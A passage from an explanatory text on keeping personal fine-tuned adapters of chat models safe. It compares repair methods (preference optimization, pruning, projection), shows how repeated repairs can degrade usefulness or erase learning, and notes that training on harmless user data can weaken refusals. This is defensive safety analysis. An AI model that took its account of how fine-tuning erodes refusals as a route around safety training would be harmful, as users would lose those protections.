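A single repair can also do harm. Zhang and colleagues found that direct preference optimization usually restored safety best but made Llama 3.1 less useful. Gemma 2 had resisted most of their attempts to make it harmful, and when they gave it more safety training, three of the six methods made it less safe. A provider that repaired every personal adapter each night as a precaution could therefore damage some that needed no repair.

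Repeated pruning could similarly degrade the model. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, setting 10% of the weights to zero left accuracy on film reviews at 93.4%, but zeroing 25% reduced it to 80.1%. If three successive repairs each removed a tenth of the remaining weights, 27% would be gone. Later training could restore some of those weights, but it could also restore harmful behavior.

Repeated projection can erase what an adapter has learned. Suppose an adapter with a single weight learns 1 unit every night, and a projection then halves the weight. The weight after each repair is 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, never exceeding 1, so after a year the adapter would hold only about one night's worth of learning. The loss would usually be smaller in practice because real projections affect some directions more than others. Still, the provider should test whether the assistant retains what it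 learned earlier, as well as whether it refuses harmful requests.

The provider could avoid a long chain of repairs by occasionally rebuilding the adapter. It would start again from the original model and train on the user's stored examples, after screening them with its latest filter. A user who types 50 messages a day supplies about 18,000 examples in a year, so this would be a fine-tuning job of ordinary size. The provider would have to keep a year of the user's messages, which some users would reasonably object to, and training on harmless examples could still weaken the model's refusals. But the provider would again have a complete dataset and a pause before the new adapter is used.
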